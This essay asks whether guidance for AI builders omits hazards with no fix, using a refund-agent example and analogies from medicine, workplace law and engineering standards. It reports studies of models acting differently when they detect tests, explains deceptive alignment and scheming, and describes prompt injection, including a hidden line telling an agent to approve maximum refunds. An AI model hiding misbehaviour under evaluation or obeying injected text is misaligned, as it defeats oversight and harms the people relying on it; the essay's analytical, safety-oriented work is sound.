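# Whether guidance for AI builders leaves out hazards that have no fix

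## Hazards, fixes and guidance for builders

Security bodies, standards agencies, legislators and AI companies all publish guidance for companies that build products on AI. Much of it pairs each hazard with a measure against it, which works well when a good measure exists. But some hazards of AI systems have no complete fix, and a few are hard even to detect. The question is whether pairing hazards with fixes leads the guidance's writers to omit these hazards, and whether they should.

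Suppose a small team is building an agent to read customers' complaints and issue refunds. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as email or a payment system. The team pays to use one of OpenAI's models and consults OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a checklist for developers who build on its models. OpenAI recommends "red-teaming" the application, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weak points, and testing it on both typical and hostile inputs. It also recommends having people review outputs wherever possible, limiting how much text users can enter, requiring users to log in, and giving them an easy way to report problems. The team follows the advice, tests the agent on several hundred complaints, sees it refund the right ones, and launches it.

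The launch assumes that the model will treat real customers as it treated the test cases. OpenAI's checklist doesn't warn that it may not, even though OpenAI's own researchers have measured such a difference. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one might fear. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

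In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

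The team also cannot correct its test results by a known amount. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by its Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. OpenAI's safety report for a recent model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and a short testing window, Apollo did not regard the low level of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match its developers' intentions.

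A low rate would not be conclusive either. The checklist's sample code uses GPT-5.6. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that the Sol version of that model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI cautioned that the drop might have a more worrying explanation than the model failing to notice tests.

### The kinds of guidance and their readers

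"Builder" covers two groups with very different powers. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the models. Application builders, like the refund team, make products with them. Both groups read practitioner guidance, as do people who don't build anything.

| Kind of guidance | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory or checklist | Advice on one problem or one product | Application builders, security staff |
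| Catalogue | A list of known weaknesses, often ranked, with measures against them | Builders, security teams and their managers |
| Standard | Practices or requirements against which an organisation can check itself | Compliance staff, auditors, buyers |
| Law | Binding duties, with penalties | Lawyers and executives of the companies it covers, regulators |
| Developer's safety framework | A model developer's own rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards | The developer's staff, outside evaluators, regulators |

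Of the guidance for builders, catalogues of risks are the most plainly presented as useful. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit project on software security, describes its list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents as "practical, actionable guidance". OWASP (2026) offers "actionable mitigations" in a companion list for applications that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and most agents. None of the ten headings in the companion list, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is devoted to a model that acts differently under test. The agent list comes closer with its entry on "rogue agents", which, SC Media reports, may behave deceptively while each of their actions looks legitimate. The gap in OpenAI's checklist is therefore not found in all guidance.

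Safety frameworks serve a different purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, required safeguards on Astra even for use inside the company, because the model could attack computer systems. An application builder can learn from such a document what the developer has committed to do, but it helps much less with designing a refund agent.

### Hazard, mitigation, fix and residual risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not anyone can do something about it. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) define a mitigation as an "action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". In their survey, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, they extracted 831 separate mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025.

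Under this definition, a mitigation can reduce risk by any amount. If the refund team caps automatic refunds at $50, it has a mitigation, even though a fraudster can still trick the agent out of $49. A fix must remove the hazard and leave the system in use. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the chosen mitigations are in place.

Seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly link their measures to particular risks, two do so implicitly, and the other four do not. Such links can be weak. In one framework that Saeri and colleagues examined, the entry for the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals against human ones is "implement AI alignment validation system". If the builder has no validation method that can detect the problem, the framework appears to address the risk but offers only a nominal mitigation, a measure that is listed for a hazard but does little or nothing to reduce it.

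Reducing a risk is only one of four classic responses to it. University of Tennessee's *Key ERM Terms* (2025), a glossary of enterprise risk management, defines all four, and they apply to the refund agent as follows:

- **Avoid:** stay out of the activity or withdraw from it. The team leaves refunds to its human staff.
- **Reduce:** act to lower the risk or its consequences. The team caps the amounts and has a person approve the unusual cases.
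- **Transfer:** move the risk to another party, preferably by contract. The team buys insurance. A wronged customer is no less wronged, but someone else bears the cost.
- **Accept:** tolerate the risk and do nothing further.

The glossary describes both avoiding and accepting as "informed" decisions. By that definition, a team that has never heard of a hazard is exposed to it but has not accepted it.

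### Three hazards without a fix

In **deceptive alignment**, a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while holding other goals that it would pursue later. Training rewards good behaviour, so a model that had its own goals and could tell when it was being observed would serve those goals best by behaving well until the observation stopped. Its test results would then look the same as those of a model with no such goals. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the related term "scheming" for a model that knowingly and deceptively pursues an objective at odds with its developer's. According to the paper, a model can scheme only if it can work out facts about its own situation and reason about how to get around oversight. Test awareness is part of the first ability, so it is an ingredient of deceptive alignment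 but far from proof of it. A model can also behave differently in a test because it has misread the task, as the models in the study by Hsu and Arnesen sometimes appear to have done. Present defences can lower the risk of deceptive alignment but cannot rule it out.

**Emergent misuse** is harmful use that comes to light only after release, because nobody foresaw it or tested for it. Suppose customers discover that the refund agent will reveal which employee handled an earlier case if they word a complaint in a certain way, and some of them use this to harass staff. A test would have caught this if the team had thought of it. Writers of guidance can't name the specific misuse in advance, so they can only describe the general type and recommend ways to notice and respond to it. OpenAI recommends a reporting channel that a person monitors, and a scrambled identifier for each user so that the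 team can trace abuse to an account. Saeri and colleagues give such work its own category, post-deployment monitoring.

**Prompt injection** is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. For example, an attacker sends the refund agent a complaint with a hidden line telling it to approve the maximum amount, and the agent obeys. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and user input apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts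 what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or mark the untrusted text, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from other text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people.

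### "No known mitigation" and "no known fix"

Almost no hazard strictly has "no known mitigation", although people often describe hazards like these that way. Not deploying the agent is an action that reduces the likelihood that it will do harm, so it meets the definition of mitigation that Saeri and colleagues use. The exceptions are hazards that the reader's own restraint cannot reduce. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and a firm that deploys no agents may still be harmed by other firms' agents.

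Some official definitions of mitigation are narrower. NIST, the US standards agency, lists avoiding, accepting, mitigating, and sharing or transferring as separate responses to risk, and one definition in its *risk mitigation* entry makes mitigation a subset of risk response. On this usage, avoiding a hazard does not mitigate it, so a hazard has no mitigation when the only defence is to leave the system switched off. Prompt injection would still have a mitigation, because capping the refunds is a risk-reducing control under any definition.

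People who say a hazard can't be mitigated usually mean that it has no known *fix*. The advisory on prompt injection, which gives a full page of advice about such a hazard, shows how easily mitigations and fixes are confused. David C writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", then sets out ways to reduce it: limiting what the system can do with ordinary software rules that do not depend on the model, making attacks harder, and keeping logs good enough to reveal an attacker's failed attempts. David C advises security teams to treat what is left as a residual risk, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system cannot tolerate that risk.

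The slip matters because the two phrases can lead to different editorial decisions. An editor who believes that nothing can be done about a hazard has some reason to cut the entry, while one who believes only that nothing will remove it still has plenty to write about.

Whether a hazard has a fix can also depend on who is trying to fix it, so a statement that it has none needs to specify for whom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, divides the work on agents among several parties. Model developers still have work to do on defences against prompt injection, while the companies that deploy agents can isolate them from other systems, give them the least access they need, and monitor them. The refund team cannot retrain the model, but OpenAI was able to train Astra against an automated attacker. On OpenAI's internal tests of injections hidden in outside content,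 the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In tests with the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are large, but the team still has to manage the remaining risk with caps and approvals, because only the team knows what its agent is able to spend. In other cases, the developer may be able to remove a flaw that an application builder can only work around.

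### The actionability filter

OpenAI's checklist is a general page for users of its models and may not have been written with agents in mind. Or someone may have considered a warning about test behaviour and dropped it because an application builder could not act on it. That would be an example of the actionability filter, a rule or habit that keeps a hazard out of guidance because its readers have no known way to deal with it. The filter can be unintentional, as when a template requires a "recommended action" and writers drop the hazards for which they have none to offer.

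Some people would defend leaving out hazards that have no fix, because guidance exists to change what readers do and an entry that changes nothing draws attention away from entries that could. Others hold that guidance must also state the risks that remain after builders have followed all of it, because the decision whether to deploy at all depends on them. A third view is that guidance omits these hazards because nobody has yet demonstrated them or can measure them, and that the lack of a fix is incidental. Prompt injection gives this third view some support, because it has no fix and OWASP still ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications.

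## The case for listing only what readers can act on

The case for leaving unfixable hazards out of guidance rests on four premises: readers have limited attention, entries they cannot act on distract them from entries they can, an order must be one its recipient can carry out, and readers who find guidance useless stop trusting it. Someone who accepts all four can still think the omitted hazards are real and serious. An editor could believe that deceptive alignment is the most serious hazard in AI and still keep it off a checklist for the refund team, which can neither retrain the model nor look inside it.

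Several fields have openly adopted a rule like this. Public health doctors use one to decide which diseases to screen for, geneticists to decide which findings to report, and US workplace regulators to decide which employers to penalise. The US government uses a similar rule to decide which software flaws to list in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

### Limited attention

Medical record systems log each warning along with the clinician's response, so clinics are a good place to study what happens when warnings pile up. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000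 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

The study tested whether clinicians ignore warnings because they get too many to sort through, or because any warning loses its effect with time. The results favoured the first explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the following months.

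The study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier review that the study cites found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Still, a drop of 30% per reminder is large, and it supports the premise that attention is limited.

The study gives much less support to the second premise. Its reminders recommended something to do, so the results show how much attention another actionable entry takes. They give no reason to think that an entry without an action takes more. An editor who wants to save readers' attention could just as well cut a minor hazard that has a fix, or put the most important entries first, as OWASP does. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of research on medical alerts, lists tiered alerts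 among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue, though so far only single-site studies have shown them to be feasible.

### Findings that doctors leave out

To justify cutting the unfixable hazards in particular, the editor must also claim that an entry is valuable only for what it leads readers to do differently. Medicine has taken this idea furthest.

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a 1968 World Health Organization book by Wilson and Jungner, sets out ten principles for deciding whether to look for a disease in people who feel well. The second is that "there should be an accepted treatment for patients with recognized disease." Others call for a suitable test, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an adequate understanding of how the disease develops. Wilson and Jungner call the ability to treat "perhaps the most important" criterion. If treating a condition early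 works no better than treating it late, the person gains nothing from an early diagnosis, and the news itself may do harm. One of their examples was mildly raised blood pressure. Nobody yet knew whether treating it helped, so they saw no case for screening programmes to alert people who had it until research had settled the question.

The principles are for screening people who have not sought help. Wilson and Jungner distinguish screening from ordinary medical practice, in which a patient comes to the doctor with a complaint. A doctor who finds an incurable disease in such a patient still tells them, even though the second principle is unmet. The refund team is more like this patient, because it opened OpenAI's checklist to find out what could go wrong with the agent it was about to launch.

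Genetics is a closer parallel because laboratories already have the information and must decide whether to pass it on. When a laboratory sequences a patient's genes to explain one illness, it can also check for variants that raise the risk of others. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) publishes a list of these "secondary findings" that laboratories should report. The current version has 84 genes, according to *Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations*. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the list is for risks with established interventions that prevent or significantly reduce illness and death. The ACMG working group tries to avoid findings that are "untreatable in the majority of cases" or that would only inform decisions about having children.

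The group's decision on ABCD1, a gene on the X chromosome, shows how strictly it applies this rule. Males with a harmful variant can develop a brain disease that doctors can treat if they catch it early, so laboratories should report the variant. Females with one harmful copy are mostly at risk of a different condition, which causes spasticity and problems with the bladder and bowel. No treatment changes its course, and the group voted against reporting the variant in females. The group also left out RUNX1, although 62% of the affected families in one study had blood cancers, partly because there is little evidence that regular blood counts or bone marrow biopsies help.

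The group has also had to decide whether avoiding something counts as a medical response. This matters for AI because a builder can always respond to a hazard by not deploying the system. People with a variant in the gene GCK have slightly high blood sugar that needs no treatment, but doctors who mistake it for ordinary diabetes treat it. Reporting the variant could prevent that. The group declined to add GCK, partly because the list generally excludes genes for which the only response is to avoid a treatment or an exposure. But it makes an exception for RYR1, because people with some variants of that gene can die suddenly if they receive certain anaesthetics.

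If editors of AI guidance followed the same reasoning, they would list a sufficiently severe hazard even if the only defence was to leave the system switched off. A builder usually gives up more by avoiding a hazard than a surgical patient does, since the patient needs only a different anaesthetic. The builder should therefore think hard about the decision, but the greater loss is a poor reason to leave the hazard out of the guidance.

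Some ethicists think the ACMG's idea of a useful finding is too narrow. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Clinical genome sequencing and population preferences for information about ‘incidental’ findings*, asked 797 Danish adults which of three genetic risks they would want to hear about if a doctor could tell them about only one. Each person made 12 such choices. The severity of the disease accounted for 21.9% of the weight in their decisions, the chance of developing it for 19.1%, whether doctors could prevent it for 15.2%, and whether they could treat it for 10.8%.

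Ploug and Holm argue that people can use bad news to plan their lives even when medicine has nothing to offer. They would add "patient actionable" genes to the list, those with strong evidence of a more than 50% chance of severe disease in the near to medium future. The survey supports them only in part. Prevention and treatment together carried 26% of the weight, more than severity alone, so respondents cared a good deal about whether anyone could help. Ploug and Holm still accept the need for a short list, because too much information would leave people less able to understand it or act on it, but they count more kinds of decision as acting on the information. For the refund team, these would include whether to launch, what to promise customers and how much insurance to buy.

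### Orders that a person can carry out

The third premise is most convincing where guidance is binding. Fining a company for failing to do the impossible would be unfair and would make nobody safer.

The "general duty clause" in US workplace safety law is enforced only against hazards that can feasibly be corrected. The clause requires employers to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Taken literally, it would make employers liable for dangers they could not remove. The *Field Operations Manual* for inspectors at OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, therefore lists four things the agency must prove: the employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its own employees were exposed; the hazard was recognised; it was causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm; and there was "a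 feasible and useful method to correct the hazard".

The fourth element goes back to a federal appeals court decision, the D.C. Circuit's *National Realty and Construction Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973). A foreman was riding on the running board of a loader when it swerved off a ramp. He jumped, and the loader fell on him and killed him. The company had a policy against such rides, but the government fined it $300 for not preventing this one. The court overturned the fine because the government had not shown what feasible steps the company should have taken. The judges reasoned that Congress had meant the duty to be "an achievable one", so a hazard that nobody could prevent did not count as "recognized" under the clause.

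This rule excludes fewer hazards than it may seem to, because a feasible method doesn't have to be a fix. OSHA can penalise an employer for neglecting a measure that would "eliminate or significantly reduce" the hazard. The clause can even cover firefighting, which nobody can make safe. Fire brigades must still assess the hazards, train their people and give them protective equipment. By this standard, prompt injection would easily qualify for a builder's checklist, since spending caps and human approval significantly reduce the damage it can do.

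Lawyers disagree about whether giving up the dangerous activity counts as a feasible method. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld OSHA's citation against the marine park SeaWorld and required it to keep its trainers behind barriers or at a minimum distance from its orcas. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented, arguing that close contact with the whales was intrinsic to the show. OSHA later proposed adopting the dissent's view in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), a proposed rule in the Federal Register that would exempt hazards integral to certain professions, such as sport and entertainment, if the employer cannot eliminate them without "fundamentally altering the activity".

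There is a good argument for such an exemption when the government gives the orders. If stopping an activity always counted as a feasible way to remove its hazards, every hazard would have a fix, and regulators could use a vaguely worded clause to shut down whole industries. But this argument is about who may decide to stop an activity. The refund team is entitled to decide that for its own agent, and it can decide well only if it knows the hazards.

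OSHA treats orders and information differently. When no specific standard covers a hazard and the agency cannot prove all four elements, but an official still thinks the employer should know, OSHA sends the employer and the employees' representative a Hazard Alert Letter that describes the hazard and suggests corrective action. The feasibility test therefore limits what OSHA can punish, and the agency can still warn about other hazards. Because the letter suggests corrective action, it is not a precedent for a warning without any. But it does show that a rule designed for penalties is a poor guide to what a voluntary checklist should contain. The court's reading of "recognized" is a poor guide for the same reason. It protects employers from unfair fines, but a checklist that adopted it would mislead readers.

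### Trust in the guidance

The last premise also has some support from medicine. Ancker and colleagues cite research in other settings showing that people respond less to an alarm once they have learned, consciously or not, that it is unreliable. *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, a survey of Dutch general practitioners, points to a common finding that clinicians accept computer advice if they expect it to help them give better care. A builder who reads "your model may be deceiving you", with no advice attached, might reasonably wonder what to do about it and skim the rest.

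Unlike a false alarm, however, a warning about an unfixable hazard may be correct. Builders may also lose trust in guidance that leaves such hazards out. If the refund team followed every item on a checklist and then lost money to a problem the checklist's writers knew about, it would have good reason to distrust the next checklist. The research on alarms doesn't show whether including these hazards or omitting them would reduce trust more.

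### What follows for deceptive alignment

On this view, deceptive alignment belongs in guidance for model developers, because they can study it, test for it and monitor their models. Guidance would omit it only when its readers can do nothing useful about it, which may seem true of application builders.

But the refund team's $50 cap limits the harm whatever the model's motives. A defender of the view could reply that the checklist should give prompt injection as the reason for the cap and leave out deceptive alignment, since the team would do the same thing either way. This is a good reply as long as the team would in fact make the same decisions.

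A warning about deceptive alignment might change what a team does even if the hazard has no fix. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 refunds correctly and the team considers raising its refund cap to $5,000. If the team is worried only about ordinary mistakes, the clean record is good evidence that the agent can be trusted with more. It is much weaker evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might behave well until it had more to gain. A team that knew this might keep the cap or continue to have a person approve large refunds. The warning would then belong in guidance that lists only what readers can act on. How much weight the team should give it depends on how likely the hazard is.

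Under this view, editors would also have to remove nominal mitigations, such as an instruction to validate a model's alignment when no working method exists. They would need to keep a record of the hazards they left out and review it regularly. The ACMG updates its list every year and has added ABCD1, which it left out of an earlier version. Lee and colleagues describe their list as a minimum. Editors of a builders' checklist would have to be equally clear that it covers only what readers can act on, or the refund team could take a hazard's absence from the list to mean that launching was safe.

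## The case for stating the hazards that remain

The opposing view is that guidance should state the hazards that have no fix, because a builder needs to know the total risk when deciding whether to launch a system at all. Hazards with good fixes add little to that total because the builder will remove them, so most of the remaining risk comes from hazards that have no fix.

Suppose the refund team expects its agent to save $60,000 a year in staff time. Ordinary mistakes would cost $50,000 a year, but testing and spending caps bring that down to $5,000. If the team's checklist covers only fixable hazards, the team will expect a gain of $55,000. But if a hazard with no fix costs another $70,000 a year even with the caps in place, the agent loses $15,000 a year. The team could follow every item on the checklist and still be wrong to deploy the agent.

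Nobody can supply a figure like the $70,000 for a hazard such as deceptive alignment, but the team can still use the calculation. Launching makes sense unless the hazard costs more than $55,000 a year, so the team can cap the agent's daily payouts low enough that even a bad failure would cost less than that before staff noticed. To set the cap, the team needs to know that the hazard exists, but not how likely it is.

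### What readers take from silence

When a checklist doesn't mention a hazard, the refund team can't tell whether the writers found it harmless, left it out because they had no fix, or never thought of it. A team about to launch has a reason to prefer the first explanation. How often builders assume that an omitted hazard is harmless probably depends on the list. Few people would expect a "top ten" to be complete, but a page called "Safety best practices" could more easily seem so.

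A note that the list covers only what readers can act on would correct that impression, but the team still wouldn't know which other hazards to ask about.

Engineers publish the internet's technical specifications in documents called RFCs, each of which must have a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), known as RFC 3552, covers what that section must contain. A protocol does not have to resist every attack, but authors "MUST describe" the attacks it protects against, the attacks it is susceptible to, and "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)".

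Authors must also consider at least six kinds of attack, including eavesdropping and replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again. A reader who finds no mention of eavesdropping can therefore tell that the section is incomplete, and has less reason to assume that the protocol is safe from eavesdropping.

RFC 3552 also calls for "a clear description of the residual risk to the user or operator", though with a plain "should" instead of the capitalised "MUST" that marks a strict requirement. One of its model passages describes certain limits on password guessing as "effective only to the extent that attackers are impatient". Equally candid descriptions would show that many mitigations are mitigations in name only.

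Rescorla and Korver's main example is email. The original specification of SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, had no security section. A later version, which they reproduce, states that "SMTP mail is inherently insecure", because even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from someone else. It adds that the only real protection is to secure the messages themselves, for example with digital signatures.

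Rescorla and Korver add a passage on spam. The protocol can't distinguish spam from other mail, and most receiving servers can't refuse all unidentified senders, because that would also block most legitimate mail. The passage describes partial measures, such as blacklists of known spammers and servers that refuse to pass on mail for strangers. Someone who runs a mail server can use all of this, though none of it eliminates spam. Britain's advisory on prompt injection follows much the same pattern.

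Requiring such statements doesn't guarantee that they will be good. RFCs already had to discuss security before 2003, and Rescorla and Korver wrote their guidelines because the security sections had been "relatively weak".

One could also object that such rules lead to overwarning, since the guidelines ask authors to describe "all known or foreseeable risks and threats". A protocol has a limited number of those, but AI has far more. MIT's database of AI risks has over 1,700 entries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A checklist that included them all would be useless, and the study of clinicians' reminders suggests that readers would start to ignore it long before it reached that length.

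But an editor can keep a list short by cutting minor hazards instead of unfixable ones. The editor would rank hazards by how much harm each entry could prevent, either by leading readers to take a precaution or by convincing them not to launch. This requires estimating how readers will respond to each entry, which is difficult, but choosing hazards by whether readers can act on them also depends on a guess about that.

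### Design first, then guards, then warnings

A developer that can meet its obligations by disclosing a hazard has less reason to remove it. Machine safety standards address this by setting the order in which designers must work.

ISO 12100 is the basic international standard for designing safe machinery. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), which is identical to the 2010 international edition, sets out its three steps:

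1. **Inherently safe design.** The designer changes the machine itself to eliminate hazards or reduce their risks, for example by making a gap too narrow for a hand to enter.
2. **Safeguarding.** Where design can't do enough, the designer adds guards and other protective devices.
3. **Information for use.** Where risks remain after both steps, "the residual risks shall be identified in the information for use".

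The standard adds that this information "shall not be a substitute" for the first two steps. It puts the steps in this order because features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and users may not follow instructions.

Under ISO 12100, therefore, a hazard goes into the guidance because the designer could not remove it, which is the opposite of how the actionability filter works. The standard treats risk reduction as adequate only if "users are sufficiently informed and warned about the residual risks", so a designer who does not disclose those risks has not met this condition.

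The standard also separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. A factory owner can train staff, supervise them and issue protective equipment, which the designer can't do from a distance. The owner learns from the designer's warning where these measures are needed. Likewise, the refund team needs to know that some prompt injections will get past OpenAI's defences to understand why its own caps matter.

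ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, puts safer design, protective measures and safety information in the same order, and requires manufacturers to tell users about significant residual risks. The machinery standard may soon apply this approach directly to AI. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the second edition of ISO 12100, keeps the concept of residual risk and extends the standard's scope to machines that use artificial intelligence or machine learning.

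Internet standards have a comparable safeguard against disclosing a weakness instead of fixing it. According to Rescorla and Korver, the group that approves the standards will generally reject a protocol without strong authentication, even if its specification describes the weakness honestly.

The comparison with machinery is limited because people understand what a saw blade does to a hand, whereas nobody knows how likely deceptive alignment is in a given model. A duty to identify residual risks is easiest to meet when the designer already understands the hazards. Still, Standards Malaysia notes that a record of few or no accidents "ought not to be taken as a presumption of a low risk", and this applies to both machinery and AI. The refund team should therefore not presume that the risk is low because it has 10,000 correct refunds.

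### Warnings that protect the seller

US product liability law also links unfixable hazards to warnings, and it shows how a warning can serve its author more than its reader. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Its section 402A makes sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defective products, which means they must pay for the harm even if they took every care.

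*§ 402A. Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, 2002) reproduces comment k to that section, which makes an exception for products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but protected people from a disease that was always fatal. Such a product, "properly prepared, and accompanied by proper directions and warning ...".

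Comment k supports stating unfixable hazards, because it allows a useful product with such a hazard to be sold as long as the seller gives a proper warning where one is called for. According to the comment, many drugs with such hazards are legally available only to physicians or on prescription. The patient then relies on someone who knows the risks and can judge whether the drug is worth taking. The refund team has a role like the physician's, because its customers will never read OpenAI's checklist and the team has to weigh the hazards for them.

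But the exception also gives sellers a selfish reason to warn, since a proper warning can leave the injured person to bear the cost. A seller who wanted as much protection as possible would mention every hazard in the vaguest terms. A notice that "AI systems may behave unexpectedly" might help its author in court, but it would not help the refund team decide whether to raise its cap. The objection is right about such vague warnings, but it is much weaker against a warning specific enough to change a decision, even if that warning also protects its author.

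Courts can reduce the incentive by requiring more than a warning. In Arkansas, according to a guide on JD Supra, a seller who relies on comment k must show that no feasible alternative design would have served the same purpose with less risk, so a warning doesn't excuse a seller who could have made the product safer.

Joseph Page, a law professor, goes further in *Generic Product Risks*, arguing against comment k and for strict liability where the danger comes from a product's design or nature. Sellers would then have to pay for injuries even if they had given an accurate warning, but they would still have a reason to warn people, because fewer injuries would mean fewer payments.

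### How much risk experts expect to remain

All these rules assume that the remaining risk is large enough to matter. The broadest evidence of what people in AI expect comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial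 losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in this scenario. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the expected severity of every risk was lower. For example, the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. But every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%.

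| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Power centralisation | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% |
| Each of the other 17 risks | Between 5% and 10% |

Deceptive alignment fits best under misalignment, which covers systems that act against their designers' goals, sometimes through deception. Mitigations reduced that risk by about eight percentage points, to 9%. The experts disagreed sharply about this risk. Some doubted that present measures would help much, while others thought current systems have no goals of their own.

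These figures are expert opinions and may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes a $100 billion loss as well as a million deaths, so the 12% estimate for environmental harm doesn't necessarily imply mass casualties. MIT Sloan cautions that the categories overlap, so readers can't add the figures into a total.

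The comparison between the two scenarios is somewhat more reliable, because an expert who exaggerates the risk in one probably exaggerates it in the other. For dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, misalignment, and competitive dynamics, the experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly half. They therefore expected much of the risk to remain even with these measures in place.

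The study does not show that the remaining risk has no fix. The scenario covered only cost-effective efforts, and Saeri and colleagues described it in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The experts weren't asked which mitigations would work. More expensive measures might remove much of the remaining risk. If no measure would, Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk might call for a different response, such as restricting deployment, halting development of the most advanced systems, or helping society adapt. People are unlikely to consider these responses if the guidance they read covers only the part of the risk that ordinary measures can remove.

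### Telling the people who could find a fix

An unmentioned hazard is also unlikely to attract money or research. The experts in the Delphi study gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Some of the remaining risks may need remedies that no builder can supply. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT project's website, suggests competition policy and labour protections for risks that arise from competition or concentrated markets. Legislators can't judge whether such measures are needed without knowing which risks builders' own efforts don't address.

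This argument is strongest for laws, standards and safety frameworks, which regulators and research funders read. It is much weaker for adding deceptive alignment to OpenAI's checklist, because the refund team can't fund alignment research and OpenAI already knows about the problem. An entry there could help only indirectly, by prompting teams to ask OpenAI what it is doing about the problem or to compare its answer with another developer's. Enough such questions from customers might affect where developers spend their money.

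The Delphi researchers plan to analyse public documents from AI developers and other large companies, to see whether the companies' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern. The researchers may have the same difficulty as the refund team. If a company's documents never mention a hazard, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has ignored it or is working on it privately.

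## The case that weak evidence, not a missing fix, explains the omissions

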